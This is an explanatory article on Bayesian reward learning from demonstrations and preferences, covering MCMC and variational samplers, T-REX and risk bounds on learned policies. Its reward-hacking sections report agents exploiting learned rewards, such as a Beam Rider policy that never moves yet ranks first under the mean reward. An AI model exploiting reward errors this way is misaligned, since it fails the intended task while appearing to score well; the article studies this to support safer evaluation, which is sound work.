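# Bayesian reward learning from demonstrations and preferences, and confidence bounds on learned policies

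## Why one learned reward function is not enough

Bayesian reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a demonstrator was trying to achieve from recorded behaviour, people's judgements about which recordings are better, or both. These methods produce a probability distribution over reward functions, which are rules that score each situation by how desirable it is. Most other methods return a single reward function. The distribution represents the uncertainty that remains after seeing the data, and researchers use it to estimate how badly a robot or a game-playing program might do when nobody can measure its performance directly.

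The methods belong to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Ramachandran and Amir framed it as a probabilistic problem in 2007, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. IRL is useful because people often find a task easier to show than to specify. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say that they can drive competently but could not write down a reward function for driving well, because they would have to put exact weights on following distance, speed, room for pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane.

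### A game with the score hidden

Beam Rider is an Atari game in which the player steers a ship, shoots enemies and avoids their fire. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) trained programs, called agents, to play it from recordings with the score and number of lives left masked, so the agents had no access to the score.

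Researchers describe a task of this sort as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ. In Beam Rider a state is the situation in the game at one moment, and an action is a movement, a shot or nothing at all. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards,

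R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less; in a game with a time limit, γ can equal 1. The expected return of a policy is the average over all the episodes it might produce, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return possible. A demonstration is a recorded trajectory of states, with or without the actions taken. The Beam Rider agent has demonstrations and everything in the decision process except R.

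### Copying the player or inferring the goal

The agent could simply copy the demonstrator through behavioural cloning, which uses the recordings as examples to learn a mapping from states to actions. This needs little compute, but errors compound because one wrong move takes the ship into a situation that no recording covers, where the next move is more likely to be wrong too. Abbeel and Ng make a similar objection to replaying an expert's trajectory on a motorway, where the traffic is different every time.

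IRL infers the reward function behind the demonstrated actions, then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find, by trial and error, a policy that earns that reward. As Ramachandran and Amir point out, an agent that knows the reward can compute a new policy when its environment changes. But Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if the reward may depend on the state an action leads to, the training data can leave it practically unconstrained wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. That particular result does not apply to rewards that depend only on the current state, such as those Brown and colleagues learn for Beam Rider.

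### What the recordings leave open

A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy then has a return of zero and is therefore optimal. Behaviour also doesn't reveal the scale of the reward. If R is multiplied by a positive constant c, every return is multiplied by c and the order of the policies stays the same.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that adding a constant c to the reward does not change the ranking of policies in a discounted task that never ends, because every policy gains the same c/(1 − γ). They treat the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) over four states as the same incentives in different units. Their proof does not carry over to games that can end early, such as Beam Rider. In such a game, without discounting, a bonus of c per step adds c times the number of steps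 played, which favours whatever policy stays alive longest.

The candidate reward functions so far differ mostly in their units, but others differ in the goal itself. Ramachandran and Amir give an example of a small decision process in which the expert keeps returning to a state s₁. The action it takes there leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. The expert may value s₁ itself, or it may value s₂ or s₃ and go to s₁ to get there. All three explanations fit the same policy.

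Potential shaping produces still more candidates. It adds γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward at each step from s to s′, where h is any function of the state. Over an endless discounted episode, these additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −h(s₀), and no action can change the starting state s₀. Each choice of h therefore gives a different reward function with the same optimal policies.

Skalse and colleagues show that some ambiguity about the reward remains even with unlimited demonstrations or unlimited comparisons between trajectories. They also show that this ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data has the same optimal policies, because an agent that computes an optimal policy can then use any of those rewards. For most kinds of data, this condition holds as long as the environment stays the same. But the result assumes unlimited data, a correct model of how people produce it,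 and an optimiser that finds the best policy, and they acknowledge that practice departs from all three assumptions. Amin and Singh offer a partial remedy, which is to watch the same expert in several environments. This is not possible for someone who only has recordings of one game. If the observer can design the environments freely, a small number of them is enough to determine the reward up to scale and an added constant, unless the reward is itself constant.

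### Linear rewards and feature counts

To compare many candidate rewards, researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum of features,

R(s) = w · φ(s),

where φ(s) is a list of k numbers that describe the state and w is a list of k weights. The features can be complicated functions of the state, so the formula is less restrictive than it looks, provided that φ captures whatever matters to the task. Abbeel and Ng derive the consequence that makes this form so useful. Because the weights do not change during an episode, they come out of the average:

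expected return = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · Φ.

The vector Φ holds the policy's feature counts, the expected sum of each feature over an episode. It depends on the policy and the environment, but not on the weights. After running the policy enough times to estimate Φ, we can compute the policy's expected return under any candidate reward with k multiplications and a sum.

In an invented version of Beam Rider, for example, the first feature counts the enemies destroyed in a step, and the second equals 1 at every step. A competent policy destroys 40 enemies in 3,000 steps, so Φ = (40, 3,000). A policy that never acts destroys none and lasts 100,000 steps, so Φ = (0, 100,000).

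| Weights w | Return of the competent policy | Return of the policy that never acts |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 40 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 69.6 | 1,000 |
| (0.99, −0.01) | 9.6 | −1,000 |

The three reward functions are almost the same, and recordings of ordinary play may not be enough to tell them apart. For example, a weaker player who destroys 10 enemies in 1,500 steps scores lower than the competent player under all three. But the policy that never acts scores very differently under each.

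Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study policy loss, which is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy being evaluated. Policy loss is only meaningful if the scale of the reward weights w is fixed, because scaling w can make any positive loss arbitrarily large or small. They therefore require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which also excludes the all-zero reward. Even with this constraint, infinitely many rewards are consistent with any given behaviour.

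Feature counts also make it possible to learn a policy without knowing the true reward. If a policy's counts are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, its expected return is within ε of the demonstrator's for every w of length at most 1, and Abbeel and Ng give an algorithm that finds such a policy. However, the guarantee is relative to the demonstrator, so recordings of mediocre play lead to mediocre play. It also requires accurate estimates of the demonstrator's counts. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, 95% confidence and an error of 1% of the largest possible return, their formula gives about ten million demonstrations as a sufficient number. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

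### Bayes' rule over reward functions

The Bayesian approach keeps all the candidates and weights them by how well they explain the data D:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

The prior P(R) expresses what one believes about the reward before seeing any recordings. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known, a prior concentrated near zero when most states probably do not matter, and one with peaks at both extremes when a few states are goals. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability of the data if R were the true reward. Computing it requires a model of how people act on their goals, based on either the actions they choose in each state or which of two recordings they prefer. The prior and likelihood together give the posterior, P(R | D). If two rewards start out equally probable and the recordings are three times as probable under one of them, the posterior odds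 are three to one in its favor. A wrong model of the demonstrator gives wrong odds, with no sign of the error in the calculation.

The denominator P(D) is hard to compute because it adds up the likelihood over every possible reward function. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing it. The algorithm starts from some weight vector w and proposes a nearby one, w′, for instance by adding random noise and rescaling. It then computes the ratio of P(D | w′)P(w′) to P(D | w)P(w), in which the unknown denominator cancels. If the ratio is 1 or more, the algorithm moves to w′. If the ratio is less than 1, the algorithm moves with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stays at w and records it again. After many thousands of repetitions, the user discards the early samples, which still reflect the starting point. The share of the remaining samples in any region then approximates that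 region's posterior probability. Every proposal needs a new likelihood, so the method is practical only if each likelihood is quick to compute.

### Reward hacking and the single estimate

A user could still reduce the samples to one reward function, a point estimate, by taking their average or the most probable one. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward has the lowest expected policy loss over the posterior. The mean reward is therefore enough for a user who cares only about average performance and can find that policy.

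The average over candidate reward functions does not show how far they disagree. This disagreement matters most in reward hacking, when a policy exploits an error in the learned reward to score highly while failing at the intended task. Brown and colleagues built a simple case in Beam Rider with a no-op policy, which never acts. It lasted 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out, and its true score was zero. Its predicted return, averaged over the sampled rewards, was 102.5. The best of four partly trained policies they tested alongside it had a true score of about 2,587 but a predicted return of only 57.6.

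Brown and colleagues suspected that episode length explained the result. Among the four policies, the better ones also survived longer, so a learned reward function could give a small reward for each step survived and still agree with the true scores. The figures fit this explanation. The no-op policy received a reward of about 0.001 per step and the best trained policy about 0.019, but the no-op policy lasted about 34 times as long.

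Because the expected return is w · Φ, averaging it over the samples gives exactly the return under the averaged weights. An engineer who had kept only the mean reward would have computed the same 102.5 and ranked the no-op policy first, even though its ship never moves. Any other point estimate also gives each policy a single number, without showing whether the data support it. Some of the individual samples gave the no-op policy a large negative return, but only someone who has kept the samples can see that disagreement. Anyone who watched the game for a minute would notice this hack, but a policy that failed while appearing to play would be harder to catch by eye.

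Brown and Niekum have more serious settings in mind, such as a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before using it, the hospital would want a high-confidence upper bound on how far the robot's policy falls short of the best one. If the bound were too high, the robot could request more demonstrations. Whether a posterior over rewards can supply such bounds depends on whether anyone can sample it for tasks as hard as playing a video game from pixels, what people's preferences between demonstrations add to the demonstrations themselves, and whether a user can trust the bounds for a policy that behaves unlike anything in the data.

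## Sampling rewards from demonstrated actions, and what it costs

MCMC needs a likelihood for every reward function it visits, which Ramachandran and Amir derive from the demonstrator's actions. They assume that the demonstrator tries to maximise total reward, takes no random actions to explore, and follows the same policy throughout. Each action then depends only on the current state, so the probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the probabilities of its individual actions.

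### The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator

The probability of each choice depends on how good the action is in the long run. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) measures this: it is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In Beam Rider, a move into the path of a slow shot has a low Q* even if nothing bad happens for another second. The demonstrator picks action a with probability

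P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. This formula is a softmax, and researchers call a demonstrator who follows it Boltzmann-rational. Such a demonstrator sometimes makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often than cheap ones. Since Q* depends on the reward function R, different rewards give the recorded actions different probabilities. The likelihood of the demonstrations is

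P(D | R) = Π exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)),

with one factor for each recorded pair of state and action. The full probability of the recording also includes the chance that each action led to the next state, but those factors are the same for every reward and cancel from the posterior.

The confidence parameter β is zero or positive and expresses how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. Suppose the first of two actions has a Q* that is 0.5 higher than the second's. The demonstrator picks the first action half the time with β = 0, about 73% of the time with β = 2, and more than 99% of the time with β = 10. The parameter also determines how much each recorded action counts as evidence. Suppose that under a rival reward function the second action is better by 0.5. If the demonstrator picks the first action, the odds against the rival grow by a factor of about 2.7 when β = 2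 and about 148 when β = 10. Setting β too high therefore tends to make the posterior too narrow.

Doubling the reward doubles every Q*, which has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β. The actions only carry information about the product of β and the reward's scale, so any estimate of that scale depends on the β the user chose. Adding the same amount to the Q* of every action in a state doesn't change the likelihood, because the extra factor cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

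### Solving the task again for every proposal

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward vectors that have one number for each state. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random reward vector R and find its optimal policy by policy iteration, which alternates between computing the value of the current policy and switching to better actions until no switch helps.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward vector R′ on the grid at random.
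3. Compute the action values of the current policy under R′. This is fairly cheap, because the values are a linear function of the reward while the policy stays fixed.
4. If some action now beats the one the policy would take, run policy iteration again, starting from the old policy. A few rounds are usually enough, because a small change in the reward tends to change the policy only slightly.
5. Accept or reject R′ by the usual MCMC rule.

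Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on randomly generated decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert had stopped learning just short of the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The inferred rewards were closer to the true ones than those from Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies had lower policy loss.

Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with a uniform prior, the chain gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states N. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They consider this harmless because the user can rescale the rewards afterwards. But if β stays fixed, smaller rewards make the demonstrator's choices closer to random, so the proof covers cases in which the data shift the odds between rewards by a limited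 factor. The constant in the bound can also be enormous, with a factor of e⁴⁰ (about 2 × 10¹⁷) when β = 1, γ = 0.9 and the largest reward is 1/N. Because the bound is an upper limit, the chain may converge much faster in practice, but the proof gives little guidance on how long to run it.

The shortcut in step 4 saves time only if policy iteration is possible. Policy iteration needs the probability of every transition and a value for every state, which nobody can write down for an Atari game seen through pixels. Without it, each proposed reward requires training a new agent by reinforcement learning. Brown and colleagues estimate that a single posterior sample for an Atari game would take more than 10 hours of training on an NVIDIA TITAN V graphics processor. A chain of 100,000 samples would then take over a million hours, or about 114 years, on one processor. More processors would help only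 partly, because each proposal starts from the reward the chain has just reached. Reusing what an agent learned under one reward might speed up training under the next, but Brown and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed.

### Walking through action values

The expensive step is going from a reward to its optimal action values. Going the other way takes a subtraction. The Bellman equation describes the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and rearranging it gives

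R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γE[max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state s′ and the average is over the states that may come next. For example, if an action has a Q* of 8, the best action in the next state is worth 10, and γ = 0.9, then the immediate reward must be 8 − 9 = −1.

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) introduce the ValueWalk sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It proposes a set of Q-values, uses them directly in the softmax likelihood, and computes the corresponding rewards only to evaluate their prior probability. The sampler needs a correction factor because equal volumes of Q-space correspond to unequal volumes of reward space, although leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples. They prove that the computed rewards are valid samples from the reward posterior.

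The calculation is also differentiable once a softmax replaces the maximum. ValueWalk can therefore use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to propose long moves it is still likely to accept. Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk the same kind of proposals, to separate their benefit from that of working with Q-values. They measured speed in seconds per effective sample, which accounts for the similarity between consecutive samples in a chain. The tests used gridworlds, small mazes in which each square is a state.

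| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | ValueWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is about 320 times faster than the original PolicyWalk. Better proposals account for a factor of about 13, and switching to Q-values for another factor of about 24. On the 9-state gridworld, the rewards sampled by the two methods did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

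The samples from this gridworld also show reward ambiguity. The expert walks to a goal square that ends the episode, and the posterior allows the goal's reward to be either positive or mildly negative. A negative reward fits if the other squares are negative too, because the expert may be hurrying to the exit to escape them.

For tasks with continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a function that approximates Q*. Bajgar and colleagues simplified the method in their experiments by using the recorded next state instead of averaging over possible next states, and by applying the prior only at a chosen set of states and actions. They tested this version on three simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander). It needed fewer demonstrations than an older variational method to produce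 policies that came close to the expert's.

ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours per run. A full run of several thousand samples therefore takes about as long as one or two samples would on Atari with the original method. But Lunar Lander describes each state with only eight numbers, and these experiments give no evidence that MCMC over the parameters of a large image-processing network would be practical.

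### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

The older variational method took only 1 to 5 minutes on the same control tasks. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning (AVRIL). Variational inference turns the sampling problem into an optimisation problem. The user chooses a family of simple distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member q that is closest to the posterior. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/posterior) over rewards drawn from q. The posterior itself is unknown, but minimising this distance is equivalent to maximising

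E_q[log P(D | R)] − KL(q ‖ P(R)).

The first term measures how well rewards drawn from q explain the demonstrations, and the second penalises q for departing from the prior.

The first term still contains Q*, and in principle each reward drawn from q needs its own Q*. Chan and van der Schaar avoid this by training two neural networks together. One gives the mean and variance of a Gaussian for the reward in each state. The other gives a single set of Q-values, which they use to predict the demonstrator's actions. A penalty with weight λ links the networks by encouraging the reward implied by the Q-values, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), to be reasonably probable under the Gaussian.

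Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that this is theoretically suspect, because a set of Q-values belongs to one reward function and cannot represent a distribution of them. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), which builds on AVRIL, raises the related problem that AVRIL's reward keeps changing while the Q-values are being fitted, whereas reinforcement learning normally holds it fixed.

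The main test used medical records, a setting where trying out policies on patients would be unethical. Chan and van der Schaar used daily records of intensive-care patients' condition and treatment, from the MIMIC-III dataset, to predict whether doctors would put a patient on a ventilator, with or without antibiotics. AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision of the methods they compared. The inferred reward for ventilation also rose as a patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. However, these results measure agreement with doctors, and without a true reward to compare against, the data cannot show whether AVRIL's uncertainty about the reward is right.

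ValueWalk allows that check in small environments. In the 9-state gridworld, Bajgar and colleagues found that AVRIL's reward distributions were much too narrow in some states, and that the true rewards of both the goal and an obstacle were extremely improbable under them. They attribute this to AVRIL's use of a single set of Q-values, since a reward tied to one Q-function can vary only a little around it. AVRIL also rated the obstacle no worse than most other squares, because the expert had never stepped on it and the original method doesn't use the environment's dynamics. Adding the dynamics fixed the second problem.

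### Putting the uncertainty on the action values

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) combines the speed of variational inference with ValueWalk's change of variables. The method, QVIRL, fits a Gaussian distribution over the optimal Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it with the Bellman equation. For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation, and a short vector that determines how strongly the pair's Q-value correlates with others. These correlations matter because the Bellman equation links the values of successive states, so an error in one tends to come with an error in the next.

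QVIRL relies on several approximations. The maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so the method takes the actions two at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance. The average of a softmax over Gaussian Q-values has no known exact formula, so QVIRL uses an approximation that shrinks the gap between two actions' Q-values when that gap is uncertain. In the earlier example with β = 2 and a gap of 0.5, the better action had a probability of 73%, which falls to about 60% if the gap has a standard deviation of 2.

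In continuous environments, QVIRL can compare the reward distribution with the prior only on batches of states, so Bajgar and colleagues must choose how heavily to weight the prior against the demonstrations, a balance that Bayes' rule would normally fix. They say QVIRL is robust to this choice.

The test of the resulting posterior used 100 random gridworlds with 64 states each and five demonstrations of at most five steps. The reference was 5,000 ValueWalk samples for each gridworld. Returns in the table are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the optimal policy gets 100 under the true reward. The last two rows give the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in the ValueWalk posterior.

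| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| True return of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| CVaR of the policy for the mean reward | 59.9 | 49.0 | −86.3 |
| CVaR of a policy optimised for CVaR | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

QVIRL's intervals contain the true reward about as often as they should, while AVRIL's miss it almost half the time. ValueWalk and QVIRL share a lead author, so the comparison is not independent. But Bajgar and colleagues gave AVRIL the environment's dynamics and chose its λ so that it matched the reference as closely as possible on ten separate gridworlds.

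They also tested QVIRL on Lunar Lander, a simulated motorway and two Atari games, Pong and Space Invaders. In the Atari games, QVIRL learned from raw pixels and 20 demonstrations by a near-optimal agent. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that learns only a point estimate, and −5.2 and 658 for AVRIL. Bajgar and colleagues describe QVIRL as the first Bayesian IRL method to train from raw pixels. This seems right for methods that use a likelihood based on actions, though in 2020 Brown and colleagues had inferred reward distributions for Atari games from preferences.

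QVIRL's Atari scores show that it can learn a good policy from pixels, but they don't measure whether its uncertainty is accurate. No one can run ValueWalk on these games to get a reference posterior, so the evidence that QVIRL's intervals are well calibrated comes from the gridworlds.

### What a fitted posterior can lose in its tails

An estimate of how badly a policy might do depends most on the rewards under which the policy does worst. A variational posterior can be inaccurate for those rewards even when its mean is accurate.

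AVRIL's distribution over rewards may be too narrow. The QVIRL experiments compared it with samples from ValueWalk in a gridworld with 9 states. In five of the states, AVRIL gave the reward a standard deviation below 0.2, while ValueWalk gave one between 40 and 64. If a policy's return has a Gaussian distribution, its 5th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. For a policy that collects one such reward, that would be about 82 points below the mean if the true standard deviation were 50, but a standard deviation of 0.2 would put it only a third of a point below. AVRIL's result was also very sensitive to λ. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 made the distribution collapse to almost a single value in nearly every state, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

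A Gaussian also has the wrong shape if the posterior is skewed. Bajgar and colleagues found that many of the reward posteriors in that gridworld had a longer tail on the negative side, so very bad rewards were more probable than a Gaussian would suggest. The error is modest at the 5th percentile and grows further into the tail. For example, a gamma distribution flipped to have a skewness of −1 has its 5th percentile about 1.88 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.645 for a Gaussian. Its 1st percentile is about 3.02 below, compared with 2.33. Bajgar and colleagues mention a family that allows for skewness, but their experiments use Gaussians.

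The most serious case is a posterior with two separate peaks. The KL divergence averages over rewards drawn from q, so it adds little penalty when q gives almost no probability to a region where the true posterior has a good deal. Suppose a policy has a return of about 50 under 94% of the posterior and about −1,000 under the other 6%. Its 5th percentile is about −1,000, but a Gaussian fitted only to the larger peak would put it close to 50 and miss the danger. The no-op policy in Beam Rider is a practical reason to worry about this, because only some of the sampled rewards exposed it as a bad policy.

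The gridworld results give limited evidence on how much QVIRL loses relative to ValueWalk. QVIRL's risk-averse policy reached a CVaR of 49.7 against ValueWalk's 62.1, and Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL captures the tail less well than the mean. But the two methods' policies for the mean reward already differ by almost 11 points of CVaR, so most of the gap exists before either method optimises for the tail. The test also favours ValueWalk because it uses ValueWalk's own posterior. Comparing the 5th percentiles that the two methods predict for the same fixed policies would be a more direct test, but the published results do not include this comparison.

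### Changing the likelihood instead

ValueWalk, AVRIL and QVIRL all reduce the computation that Bayesian IRL needs, but they keep its model of the demonstrator. The user still has to choose β, and a faster algorithm does not correct a bad choice. Bajgar and colleagues tested the effect of this choice by training QVIRL with four values of β on demonstrations from experts that ranged from nearly random to optimal. With little data, QVIRL did best when it assumed that the expert was less reliable than it really was. Overall, slightly underestimating the expert's reliability did less harm than overestimating it. More fundamentally, the softmax assumes that the demonstrator is most likely to choose the best action in every state. A weak player who consistently makes the same mistake does not fit that assumption at any positive β, and the posterior will tend to favour rewards under which the mistake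 is a good move.

Brown and colleagues instead replaced the likelihood. Their method, Bayesian REX, uses a person's preferences between pairs of recorded trajectories and computes the probability of each preference from the trajectories' returns. Adding up the rewards along a recording doesn't require Q*, so no agent has to learn the game while the sampler runs. But someone must supply the preferences, and Chan and van der Schaar object that these will not always be available.

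Brown and colleagues compared the two likelihoods on gridworlds small enough to run standard Bayesian IRL. When the demonstrations were mediocre but ranked, Bayesian REX was always significantly better, even against a version of Bayesian IRL designed to learn from both good and bad examples. With more than five optimal demonstrations and no human rankings, Bayesian IRL was significantly better. In that test, Bayesian REX had to generate its own preferences by treating random behaviour as worse than the demonstrations, and these preferences gave it little information about the difference between good play and the best play.

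## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations: T-REX

A reward can be learned from poor demonstrations if they are ranked. When a person judges that one game went better than another, the learned reward only has to score the better game higher. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* to build Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which learns one reward network from demonstrations ordered from worst to best. An agent then trains on the learned reward and can play better than any of the demonstrations.

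### What a ranking adds

A follow-up paper by Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, gives a simple example. An expert can move to any of three states and always moves to the best one. A reward of 1 for that state and 0 for the other two explains this behaviour perfectly, even if one of the two is far worse than the other. But if the environment changes so that the best state is out of reach, an agent with this reward has no reason to avoid the worst one. A ranking of all three outcomes rules out this reward.

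With a linear reward, preferring trajectory B to trajectory A means that w · (Φ_B − Φ_A) > 0, where Φ_A and Φ_B are the trajectories' feature totals. Each comparison therefore divides the space of weight vectors in two and rules out one side. Brown and colleagues estimate that if the comparisons are random, each one removes about half of the remaining wrong weight vectors, so seven would remove 99%. Comparisons from a ranking are less informative because some of them imply others. Twelve ranked demonstrations give 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours in the ranking imply the other 55, because if B beats A and C beats B, then C must also beat A.

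The same paper gives a condition under which the learner is certain to outperform the demonstrator. The demonstrator's return must fall short of the best possible return by more than

ε_Φ + 2ε / (1 − γ),

where ε is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the feature counts of the learned policy and those of the truly optimal one. For example, if γ = 0.99 and the learned reward is off by at most 0.01 in every state, the second term is 2. A weak demonstrator therefore leaves more room for error. The condition does not help a user decide whether to trust a particular reward, because both error terms depend on the true reward, which the user does not know.

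### The Bradley-Terry model

T-REX needs a probability for each comparison, and it takes this from the Bradley-Terry model. If R(A) and R(B) are the sums of the rewards along two trajectories, then

P(B preferred to A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

This is the softmax from action-based IRL with β = 1, applied to two recordings instead of the actions in one state. The probability depends only on the difference between the returns. For example, a difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%.

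The reward is a neural network with parameters θ, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss

L(θ) = −Σ log P(B preferred to A),

where the sum runs over the pairs in which B ranks above A. If the network gives B a return 2 higher than A's, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it gives A the higher return by the same margin, the pair adds 2.13. A reward of zero everywhere, which is consistent with any demonstration in ordinary IRL, adds 0.69 for every pair, so training moves away from it as soon as the network finds anything that separates good games from bad ones.

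Learning the reward is therefore a classification problem. T-REX keeps only the final trained network, whereas Bayesian REX treats the same formula as a likelihood and samples many rewards.

### Training on snippets

For most of their Atari games, Brown and colleagues saved a copy of a game-playing agent every 50 training updates and recorded 12 full episodes from these partly trained copies. They ranked the episodes by their true scores, then hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. The network receives four consecutive frames at a time and outputs one number. T-REX does not use the demonstrator's actions.

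Twelve episodes are very little data for a network with thousands of parameters, so T-REX trains on short snippets of them:

1. Pick two episodes at random, one ranked above the other.
2. Cut a snippet of 50 to 100 observations from the worse episode.
3. Cut a snippet of the same length from the better episode, starting at the same time step or later.
4. Label the second snippet as the preferred one, and repeat until there are 6,000 pairs.

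Some of these labels are wrong, because a good game can include ten seconds of poor play. The start-time rule in step 3 removes one common source of error. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the end of a weak game may show more missing bricks than the start of a strong one. Labelling the strong game's opening as better would teach the network that missing bricks are bad. The rule also encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses. In Enduro, a racing game, training on snippets produced agents that scored no points, so Brown and colleagues instead used 2,000 pairs of full episodes with most of the frames removed.

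Because the two snippets are equally long, adding a constant to the reward of every observation adds the same amount to both, and the loss doesn't change. The comparisons therefore cannot determine how much the agent should gain or lose just by surviving another step. To avoid problems of scale, Brown and colleagues then pass the learned reward through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The agent therefore earns a positive reward at every step it survives.

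In the last stage, an agent trains on this reward for 50 million frames with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Results on Atari

The T-REX scores below are averages over 30 episodes for the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. The last column comes from the follow-up paper, in which Brown and colleagues trained PPO for the same number of frames with a reward of +1 per step.

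| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | +1 for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −5 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 624 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It also beat two imitation methods, behavioural cloning from observation and Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), in seven games. GAIL rewards an agent for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. Behavioural cloning scored below the average demonstration in every game.

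However, beating the demonstrations is a weak test of the learned reward. A survival reward of +1 per step contains no information about the task, but an agent trained on it also beats the best demonstration in five of the seven games where a comparison is possible, and beats T-REX in Beam Rider. The best evidence that T-REX learned something about the task comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent can make an episode last indefinitely by doing nothing, and from Breakout, where T-REX scored about three times as much as the agent trained on the survival reward.

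T-REX scored 0 in Hero, a maze game in which the player blows up walls, fights enemies and rescues people. Brown and colleagues attribute this to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game. They found the same weakness when T-REX learned from recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score. It beat the best human recording in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but fell short in two maze games with several objectives, scoring 0 against 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge and 551 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman.

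In Pong, the network overfitted to the demonstrations and learned to reward long, close games. All twelve demonstrations were losses, and the weaker ones were heavy defeats, so long, close games were the best outcome in the data. The agent's average score of −2 was better than the best demonstration's score but still a loss.

T-REX achieved its highest score relative to the demonstrations on Q\*bert, even though Brown and colleagues found only a weak relationship between predicted returns and true scores on new episodes. The agent had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations showed. Since an agent trained on the survival reward also scores 17,074, Q\*bert seems to give high scores for several kinds of behaviour that have little to do with what the network learned. A high score in this game is therefore poor evidence that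 the learned reward is good.

### Errors in the ranking

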